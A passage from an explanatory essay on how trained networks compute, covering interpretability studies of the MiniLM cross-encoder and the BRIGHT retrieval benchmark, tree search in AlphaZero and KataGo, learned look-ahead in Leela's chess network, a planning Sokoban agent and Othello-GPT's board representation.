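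A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Lu and colleagues suggest that the formula may be missing non-linear effects, other attention heads, the layers of neurons between the attention steps (which they didn't study) and world knowledge from the network's early training. They add that other word-counting formulas rely on similar quantities, so the network might equally well resemble one of those. The formula also included rarity and soft term frequency as separate inputs, as well as their product, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network multiplies them.

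The reconstruction was worse at ranking than at predicting scores. Its median nDCG@10 was 43, while MiniLM and plain BM25 both got 50. The test was narrow, since the only candidates were BM25's top ten documents. Even so, the unexplained part of the score evidently affects the order of the results.

### Where other cross-encoders differ

A circuit found in one small network might be unique to that network. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied MiniLM and two larger models, MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large. They tested all three on web queries like those in the training data and on other material, including medical and financial questions.

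When MiniLM's heads were ranked by importance with a gradient-based method, which doesn't involve patching, eight of the top ten were among the thirteen matching heads that Lu and colleagues had identified. Two quite different methods therefore pick out much the same heads. All three models contain matching heads. Those in the early and middle layers mostly link a word in the query to the same word in the document. Heads that link different words with related meanings come later, after the network has used the surrounding words to revise each word's vector. The results then collect in the query words before moving to the summary token in the last few layers.

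The models need these exchanges to rank familiar material. When Vast and colleagues blocked all information from passing between the query's words and the document's words in every layer, all three models ranked web passages no better than chance. On unfamiliar material, the two MonoBERT models kept some of their accuracy, and nobody has yet explained how.

The models also combine the evidence differently. MiniLM computes most of its relevance judgement at the individual word positions and transfers the result to the summary token within one to three layers. MonoBERT-large moves less processed information into the summary token and refines it there over several layers, and MonoBERT-base does some of each. MonoBERT-large is also the most likely to rate an irrelevant passage as relevant because it shares the query's words. On such passages, its two most distinctive matching heads no longer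 stand out from its other heads.

MiniLM may even treat a document as relevant by default and subtract points for signs that it isn't. Several of its heads are more active when the document is irrelevant. Vast and colleagues also blocked all attention except the summary token's attention to itself. As they increased that attention step by step, MiniLM's estimate of relevance rose, even though the document was unrelated to the query. They ran this test on only one query-document pair and treat the idea as preliminary. The idea is compatible with the linear formula, since adding points for matches and subtracting them for missing matches can produce the same scores, so a correlation between scores can't distinguish the two procedures.

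### Queries that share no words or topic with the answer

Someone asks on a gardening forum whether the water that collects under plant pots is safe to reuse. A useful page explains that soluble salts build up in soil and damage roots, but it doesn't mention pots or watering. To see that the page is relevant, a reader has to work out that the water picked up salts from the soil and that pouring it back would return them.

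This example comes from *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,384 queries of this kind. Seven of its twelve datasets use posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A passage counts as relevant if an accepted or popular answer linked to its page and three annotators agreed that it helps with the question. The annotators also searched Google for each post and added unhelpful pages on the same topic, so a system that matches by topic will tend to pick the wrong ones. The queries in the other five datasets are programming or mathematics problems, and their relevant documents are mostly solved problems that need the same algorithm or theorem, often in a completely different story.

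BM25 scored 14.5, and the best of the other models that Su and colleagues tested scored 22.5. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) later reproduced both figures. Most of the other models were embedding models, which turn the query and each document into separate vectors and rank the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. One of them had scored 59.0 on an ordinary benchmark but scored only 18.3 in this test.

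Su and colleagues also tested the same version of MiniLM that Lu and colleagues analyzed. Re-ranking BM25's top ten documents with it lowered the score from 14.3 to 13.1, and re-ranking the top hundred lowered it to 8.3. The circuit suggests a reason for the drop. A network that gives higher scores to documents with repeated or related words will move up pages on the right topic, and the annotators had deliberately filled the collection with such pages.

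Changing the query helped far more than improving the matcher. Su and colleagues asked language models to identify the problem in each post, think through what a relevant document would contain and draft an answer. They then replaced the original query with this text, in effect giving the search engine a reasoning trace. With text from GPT-4, BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, the highest of the July 2024 scores on the leaderboard that Su and colleagues keep. For the gardening question, a word counter can find the page if the text mentions salts and roots. The language model connects the pots to the salts before BM25 runs, and BM25's formula is unchanged.

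### How the best systems of 2026 find these documents

Later systems have mostly improved how the query is prepared. INF-X-Retriever reached 63.4 in December 2025, and it still led the full benchmark on 13 March 2026, according to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski et al., 2026). Its developer, INF, says that a language model first reduces the query to its underlying intent, and an embedding model then compares it with the documents once, with no re-ranking.

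Most of the improvement seems to come from the rewriting. On a long-document version of the benchmark, INF reports a score of 30.5 for the embedding model alone and 54.6 for the complete system. On the ordinary version, *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports 26.3 for an INF embedding model that appears from its name to be the same one.

INF avoids having the language model draft an answer. It argues that the search is redundant if the model can answer correctly, and that a wrong draft can lead the search to the wrong documents. The risk from a wrong draft is real, but the redundancy argument is weaker, because people often want a document that supports an answer they already have.

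Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, let a language model run the search. It receives the first results, writes notes, sends any number of new queries to an embedding model and returns a ranked list. It rephrases queries that fail, splits complicated ones into parts and uses what it finds to choose the next query. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, this raised the score on BRIGHT from 38.3 to about 51. With gpt-oss-120b, a weaker language model, and the same embedding model, the score was 41.3.

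This system does less well than INF's on BRIGHT but better when the material changes. On a benchmark of business documents, it scored 69.2, against 51.0 for INF-X-Retriever. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave INF's system their own embedding model, it reached 62.3, slightly below the 64.4 that the embedding model gets with the original queries. The query rewriting that works so well on BRIGHT therefore slightly lowered the score on this benchmark. However, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' system took 107 seconds on average for each query on the business documents, compared with 0.67 for ordinary retrieval, and the language model had to process about 764,000 tokens.

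The extra reasoning can also happen inside the retriever. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes AURA, a model that generates its own reasoning about a query before matching. AURA scores 34.7, while the best retriever it was compared with reached 32.1 with queries expanded by GPT-4.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the retriever. Their language model searches the raw text with command-line tools such as grep, which finds lines containing an exact string. It averaged 68.5 on a mixture of BRIGHT and other datasets, 21.5 points more than the best conventional system they tried. That average isn't comparable with INF's 63.4, which covers all twelve BRIGHT datasets. But grep's exact pattern matching is even simpler than BM25, and it was sufficient when a language model chose the strings and read the results.

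It is less clear whether the language model infers what to look for or remembers it. BRIGHT's forum posts are public, so a model may have read the answer that links to the right page. Su and colleagues tested a form of this worry by training an embedding model further on the StackExchange material, and its average score only fell from 20.5 to 20.4. This result is reassuring about embedding models but provides little evidence about a much larger language model that writes the query, since such a model could recall the advice about salts and put it in its own words.

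### The four questions applied to search engines

BM25's intermediate quantities represent only word counts. MiniLM has internal states that track similarity of meaning and word rarity, and ablation and editing show that its scores depend on them. BM25 applies the same procedure to every word. MiniLM's matching heads nearly do the same for repeated words, but its links between related words, such as "Quebec" and "Toronto", depend on the particular words. MiniLM works on new subjects as long as relevant documents resemble the query, but it fails on BRIGHT, where they often don't. Neither program treats a document as support for a conclusion. The philosopher John Searle made a similar objection to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program. By Buckner's standard, MiniLM's similarity judgements could be a modest form of inference within their range, but MiniLM cannot connect plant pots to soil salts.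 In the systems that do find the page about salts, a language model usually makes that connection, so whether they reason depends mainly on what the language model is doing.

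## How game programs combine tree search with trained networks

In the retrieval systems that do best on BRIGHT, a language model determines what to search for and a simpler program does the matching. Game programs also combine two parts, which are easier to tell apart. One is tree search, which examines possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. Programmers write it out step by step, so understanding it doesn't require probes or patching. The other estimates how good a position is, and in most of the strongest programs it is now a trained network.

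### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has three possible replies to each. The program scores the six resulting positions, and a higher score means a better position for the program.

| Move | Scores after the three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 8 | 2 |

The minimax rule scores each move on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. A is therefore worth 3 and B 2, so the program plays A, although B has the higher average. In a deeper tree, the program works upwards from the final positions, taking the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on its own.

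Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. Once the program has found that A guarantees 3 and that one reply to B leads to 2, it can skip the other two replies, because B can't be worth more than 2. The saving depends on the order in which the program scores the replies. If it had scored the 9 and the 8 first, it would have had to score all three. With 36 legal moves in every position, two moves by each side lead to about 1.7 million final positions. Alpha-beta scores fewer than 3,000 of them if it always tries the best move first.

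The step that skips a reply is a small deductive argument. B is worth at most 2 and A is worth 3, so A is better. This reasoning holds in any game and for any way of scoring positions, but its premises are the scores, and most of a chess program's scores are estimates because it can seldom follow the tree to the end of the game.

### Deep Blue's evaluation function

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, is the classic example of a machine that wins by calculation. But it also scored patterns at the ends of its search branches, using an estimate that people had built by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how programs of this type work. They measure features such as material, the mobility of the pieces, pawn structure and the safety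 of the king, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Minsky's letter recogniser adds up evidence in much the same way, but for the chess programs, grandmasters helped to choose the features and engineers tuned the weights partly by hand.

The sum is reliable only in quiet positions. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, a count of the pieces shows a gain of one pawn, although the opponent is about to take the queen. These programs therefore play out captures and other forcing moves before applying the formula. Stockfish, the leading chess program, still uses alpha-beta but has replaced its hand-built formula with a small neural network.

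### AlphaZero's tree search

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and then AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Each program has a single network with two outputs. One output gives each legal move a probability, as a policy network does. The other estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, as a value network does.

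The tree grows by one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the network hasn't yet evaluated. The network evaluates it once, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each step the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

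$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives this rule for AlphaGo Zero. *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the policy assigns to it, and *N* is the number of simulations that have followed it from position *s*. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The exploration term is large for moves the policy favours and shrinks as more simulations follow them.

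Suppose *c* is 1 and a chess position has three legal moves, with 16 visits between them. The square root of the total visits is 4.

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 0.60 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4/13 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 4/4 = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Pawn advance | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

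The next simulation follows the sacrifice, although the rook move has a higher probability and a higher average. If the new position is worth 0.45, the sacrifice's average rises to 0.15 and its total to 0.40, and the program follows it again. If the position is worth −0.35, the total falls to 0.20 and the program returns to the rook move. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

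Averaging would have wrongly favoured B in the minimax example. AlphaZero largely avoids that error because it uses the same selection rule for the opponent's replies, so most visits to B would go to the reply that leads to 2 and pull B's average down. Silver, Hubert and colleagues also see an advantage in averaging, because errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel, whereas minimax can carry the largest of them to the top of the tree.

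A trained network makes the tree search much more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the version of Stockfish it faced, and lost none of their 100 games.

### Training the network to predict the tree search

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights, so it plays badly at first. In every position of its practice games, the program runs the tree search and records the share of visits each move received. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy output matches those shares and its value output predicts the final result of the game.

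Suppose that 100 simulations in the chess position above give the rook move 30 visits, the sacrifice 65 and the pawn advance 5. The targets π are then 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, while the network's own probabilities *p* were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of it. The sum, with its minus sign, comes to 1.05 for the present probabilities. It would fall to its minimum of 0.79 if they matched the visit shares exactly, so training shifts probability from the rook move to the sacrifice.

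Silver and colleagues describe the tree search as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes in one set of move probabilities and returns a better one. Training stores the improvement in the network's weights, and the next tree search uses the updated network. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

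This training complicates the contrast between calculating and recognising, because the patterns the network learns are largely patterns in what a tree search would choose. However, a network can learn to predict a procedure's results without learning the procedure. Some results also seem harder to learn than others. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

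### Playing strength without tree search

To measure what the network contributes, researchers can switch off the tree search and have the program play the policy's most probable move. They usually report strength as an Elo rating, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%. Ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable, but three programs have ratings on a single scale both with and without tree search.

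| Program | Without tree search | With tree search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| KataGo (Go, 2022) | 2,738 | 4,500 | 1,762 |
| Small self-play chess program (2026) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. It puts the network alone at the level of a weak professional, and the full program beyond any human once it runs more than 128 simulations a move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that gained less and less from each increase in tree search. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations a move added only 137 points.

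The strongest chess network without tree search belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as a transformer that treats the 64 squares as tokens. The new design added over 100 rating points to the full program, which includes tree search and later beat Stockfish in major tournaments. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for the network alone. The full program was rated 3444 in April 2026, and Stockfish 3652, on a list cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The two Leela ratings come from different pools, so the gap of about a thousand points is only approximate.

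Some researchers call such networks "grandmaster-level", which is probably an overstatement. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained an earlier network to imitate Stockfish. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but Miłosz and colleagues point out that it reached only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but grandmasters need a rating of 2500. Nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of human championship games.

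Trained networks are still very good at finding tactics without tree search. Leela's network alone solves 93.9% of a set of 100,000 chess puzzles. It finds 99.9% of forced mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. A longer mate requires more correct moves in a row, but this alone can't explain the drop, because if every move were as easy as a mate in one, the network would still solve about 99.7% of the mates in five. A minimax search that reaches the end of every line finds any forced mate, however unusual the position.

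Further training hasn't closed the gap. Miłosz and colleagues had the network play against itself without tree search and rewarded it for winning, which raised its rating by at most about 17 points. When they trained it on puzzles instead, its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8% but its rating fell by 258 points, so puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of playing strength.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected chess puzzles in which an earlier Leela network seems to find the winning move in its middle layers but chooses another. When they ran the tree search used in training on these puzzles, the winning move got the most visits in 99.4% of them. In 97.0%, the network's own value output already rated the position after the winning move as better than the position after the move it had preferred. The tree search therefore needed no extra chess knowledge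 to correct the choice, only the same weights applied to later positions. These are favourable cases, however, because the study kept only puzzles in which the network could find the rest of the solution after the first move.

### The encircling attack on Go programs

Tree search helps less when the network makes the same mistake in every position it evaluates. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In their paper on adversarial policies, Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. The program leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack still worked when KataGo ran ten million simulations a move, and one of the researchers learned to beat KataGo with it.

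Averaging evaluations cancels their errors when some are too high and others too low. Here almost every position in the tree contains the same ring, so the errors are in the same direction and a larger tree only repeats them. The program could discover the danger by following the moves as far as the capture, but it presumably gives those lines few visits because the network rates the ring as safe and moves that defend it as having little value.

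KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) trained the attacker further to test this defense. The new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network, which used 4,096 simulations a move. The developers then added positions from that attack to the training data. Another version of the attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% against the May 2024 network, even when that network used 65,536 simulations a move.

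The win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the extra training helped. But the new rings use shapes that make little difference to correct play, and human players handle them easily. A ring lives or dies by the same rule as any other group, so if the network had learned to apply that rule to rings in general, it shouldn't have needed new examples for each kind. Its judgement of rings therefore looks content-specific in Shea's sense, although these results come from games and don't show what the network computes.

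### Whether the tree search does the reasoning

The tree search has much of what the accounts of reasoning require, although this does not show that the network only recognises patterns. The search represents future positions explicitly, and the choice of move depends on them. Its procedure is content-independent, since AlphaZero used the same one for chess, shogi and Go. The search also lets the program correct a first choice that turns out to have bad consequences.

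Tree search accomplishes little by itself. As Minsky pointed out, it needs some way of choosing among the possibilities. In AlphaZero, the network makes that choice at every step and supplies the estimates that the search averages. Before AlphaZero, chess programs that used this kind of search without such a network were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. If reasoning includes knowing which possibilities deserve attention, part of the reasoning takes place in the network.

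Alpha-beta search comes close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a bare inferential transition, a minimal kind of inference. Its programmers built the rule into it, and the rule follows from the structure of the tree. To count it as inference, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still have to accept comparisons of numbers as logic and a list of moves as something like a sentence. AlphaZero's running averages fit less well because they are statistical estimates from a sample that the program chooses as it searches. Boghossian's account excludes both kinds of search, as it does every other machine process.

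Even if the network only recognises patterns, the whole program could still reason. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper is calculating, even though recognising the digits and remembering that seven sixes are 42 are not calculations. If a program couldn't reason because one of its parts doesn't, then people couldn't reason either, because individual neurons don't.

A program doesn't reason just because it contains a part that could, since that part might not influence the answer. A better test is whether the tree search can overturn the network's first choice for a good reason. The search does this in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, but not when KataGo misjudges a ring. In many ordinary positions, it confirms the move the network already preferred, so the result would have been the same without it.

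KataGo's failure can also be described as good reasoning from a false premise. Someone who wrongly believes that a bridge is sound, and infers that it is safe to cross, has still made an inference. On this view, the attack exposes a gap in the program's knowledge. KataGo does worse by Pantsar's robustness criterion, because a ring of stones is not unusual in Go. Both views can be right if KataGo reasons, but only within limits set by its network's judgements.

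The bare network is harder to classify. Unlike the dog classifier, it chooses an action, so it could make practical inferences by Buckner's standard if the features it compares fit together in the right way. It may also consider future moves without an explicit tree, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

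## What a game-playing network computes before it picks a move

Without its tree search, Leela's chess network receives one position and returns a probability for each legal move. No program generates the positions those moves lead to. The network could still take later moves into account if training had built something like look-ahead into its weights, or it might rely only on features of the current board, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. Both methods can produce the same moves, so researchers have looked inside the network to find out which it uses.

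### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer Leela transformer. The network computes a move's final score from the vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. They guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

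The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the player's own next move. The researchers discarded the puzzles that the main network got wrong. They also discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for them. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

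Activation patching needs a second board for each puzzle, and the difference between the two boards should matter mainly to a player who looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept the ones that strongly affected the main network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the main network on the original puzzle while replacing its activity at one square in one layer with activity from the altered board.

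They measured the damage as the fall in the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they found the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Overwriting this square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

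The important square also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, in the middle layers h4, and near the end g6, where the knight is about to land. So something must carry information from h4, the later move's square, to g6, the earlier one's. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that does this. They zeroed only one of its 4,096 attention shares, the one through which g6 receives information from h4. In more than 10% of puzzles this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, and it generally lowered them far more than zeroing the other 4,095 shares together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so this head can't be the only route.

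Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. A "knight head", for instance, attends to squares that a knight could reach. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information away from that move's square. The network could still represent a rook on h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

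Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

A sceptic could reply that the network recognises a familiar combination, a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate, and that any detector for this combination would have to use h4. Training the network to predict the results of tree search would encourage it to learn such combinations. But the piece-head experiment is hard to explain as recognition of a fixed picture, because it shows the network using what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached. Jenner and colleagues claim only that some kind of look-ahead matters in many difficult tactical positions. They don't know the exact algorithm, they followed only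 one line of play in each puzzle, and their filters kept just 2.5% of the original puzzles.

### Longer and competing lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network's look-ahead over more moves. The square of the fifth move often measurably affects the network's choice. Probes of the network can also predict the seventh move's square better than probes of a random network can, but still not well. Cruz puts the limit of the look-ahead at about the seventh move.

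The strength of the look-ahead depends on the pattern of captures. The fifth move's square matters a lot when the opponent has just captured the piece the player moved on the third move, but hardly at all when the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The head that Jenner and colleagues found also works best after the opponent captures the player's piece, and it is more active when the line ends in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head stands out.

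This head responds to similar patterns whether they occur at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A network that had memorised a separate trick for each distance would probably use a different part for each. The reuse suggests that the network has a general step it can apply further along a line of moves, though only for certain kinds of line.

Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested whether the network compares different lines. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability near one half. When Cruz disturbed the third move's square in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The prospects of one line therefore affect the network's choice between the two, as they would in a simple search.

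Cruz concedes that these experiments can't settle whether this is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". Both descriptions may be correct. The network learned from examples to respond to patterns of captures, and as part of its response it represents a move two turns ahead and uses the consequences of that move.

### How the last layer overrides the solution

A network can also compute a good move and then play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues read a move from each layer of this network by removing the later layers' contributions and feeding the result to the normal output stage. Playing strength rises with depth, slowly in the middle layers and steeply at the end. Moves read just before the last layer correspond to a rating of about 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the complete network.

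Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" when a middle layer of the network favours a winning move but the final output is a different move. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In 87.3% of them the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

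The middle layers could have found the right move by luck or through a crude preference for checks and captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, as did the single attention share in layer 12. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The puzzles themselves may explain part of that gap, since probes on a random network also did worse on them. Sandmann and colleagues also selected forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the winning move was still the favourite just before the last layer. Cutting the layer 12 attention share removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead had put it there in at least those cases.

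The override happens late, mostly in the neurons of the last layer. To find the cause, Sandmann and colleagues used measures that Stockfish's programmers once wrote by hand, such as the safety of the player's own king and the opponent's threats. They calculated how the moves favoured by each layer would change these measures. The early and middle layers favour attacking moves, and the late layers shift towards safer ones.

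The researchers then added a fixed vector to the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to weaken its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random vectors helped far less.

This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the override, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often the change merely uncovers a hidden solution. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Since the answer to a chess puzzle is often a sacrifice, making the network play less cautiously will produce some right answers even when there is no hidden solution to uncover.

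On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that the network learns to predict gives the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the override doesn't match the training target. Positions like these were probably too rare in the training games to correct a preference that helps the network elsewhere. The last layer adds about 600 rating points overall.

The forgotten puzzles undermine the common inference that a network containing an algorithm also behaves according to it. In these puzzles, the look-ahead runs and affects the output, since disabling it makes the winning move less probable, but other parts of the network outweigh it. Patching experiments can miss this because they show that a circuit contributes to a decision, but not whether other contributions outweigh it. A wrong move also does not prove that the network failed to find the right one. Researchers have reported similar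 overrides in language models.

All of this is compatible with real look-ahead. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for interference by another process, and here that process may be the network's preference for safe play, since weakening that preference changes the network's choice.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network has a memory laid out like the board, which it updates three times before each move. Its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no tree search.

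Bush and colleagues define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does next. To look for such sequences, they trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent will later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Each probe received only the network's memory for that one square, but still did far better than a probe given the board itself.

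When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes in its memory became more accurate.

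They also tested whether the routes guide the agent. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then added vectors from the probes to the network's memory. These vectors marked squares on the short route as ones that the agent (or the box) would never use, and marked the start of the long route with the correct direction. An attempt succeeded if the agent completed the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with vectors from untrained probes.

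| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The high success rates show that the agent uses these representations. They are weaker evidence that it forms long-term plans, because Bush and colleagues renewed the marks on the short route at every step, and doing so might steer the agent one move at a time. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is also weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples.

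Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provide much of the missing mechanism by reading the weights of a similar network. Its memory includes sets of numbers with one number for every square. A high number in one set means that a box on that square will go right, and other sets stand for the other directions. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
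2. Its weights extend each piece by a square at a time. If a box is to go right from one square, the number for "right" rises on the square to its right, where the box would arrive.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, leaving room for another.
4. When two directions compete on the same square, each lowers the other's number until one wins.

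The network has therefore learned where a push leaves a box, which is part of the game's rules. It prefers short routes, apparently because they usually connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 sets that hold routes had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 sets reduced it by 10.5%. Since the account comes from the weights, it should apply to any level, whereas a patching result covers only the kind of input tested. The account is still incomplete, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of the sets.

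They also found that probes are imprecise. Editing the sets for the agent's own movements changed its next move as intended in 53.2% of attempts, while editing along a probe's vector did so in 20.7%. Probes give weight to sets that merely accompany the plan as well as to those that hold it.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Leela and the Sokoban agent receive the board as input. Othello-GPT, a small language model, receives only a list of moves such as "C5" and has to predict a legal next move. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands.

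In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any indication that a board exists. Its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another copy after removing every game that opens with C5, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

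A game-playing network might represent the board, or it might rely on statistics about which moves tend to follow which. Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. They then altered the activity so that the probe's output changed the colour of a single disc, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the activity was left unaltered. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Stored move sequences couldn't explain that result, because no legal sequence leads to those boards.

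Their probe was a small neural network, and simpler linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour. The model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the same disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" are over 99% accurate in the later layers, and adding a vector to the model's activations can change how it represents a square and which moves it predicts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned the layout of the board.

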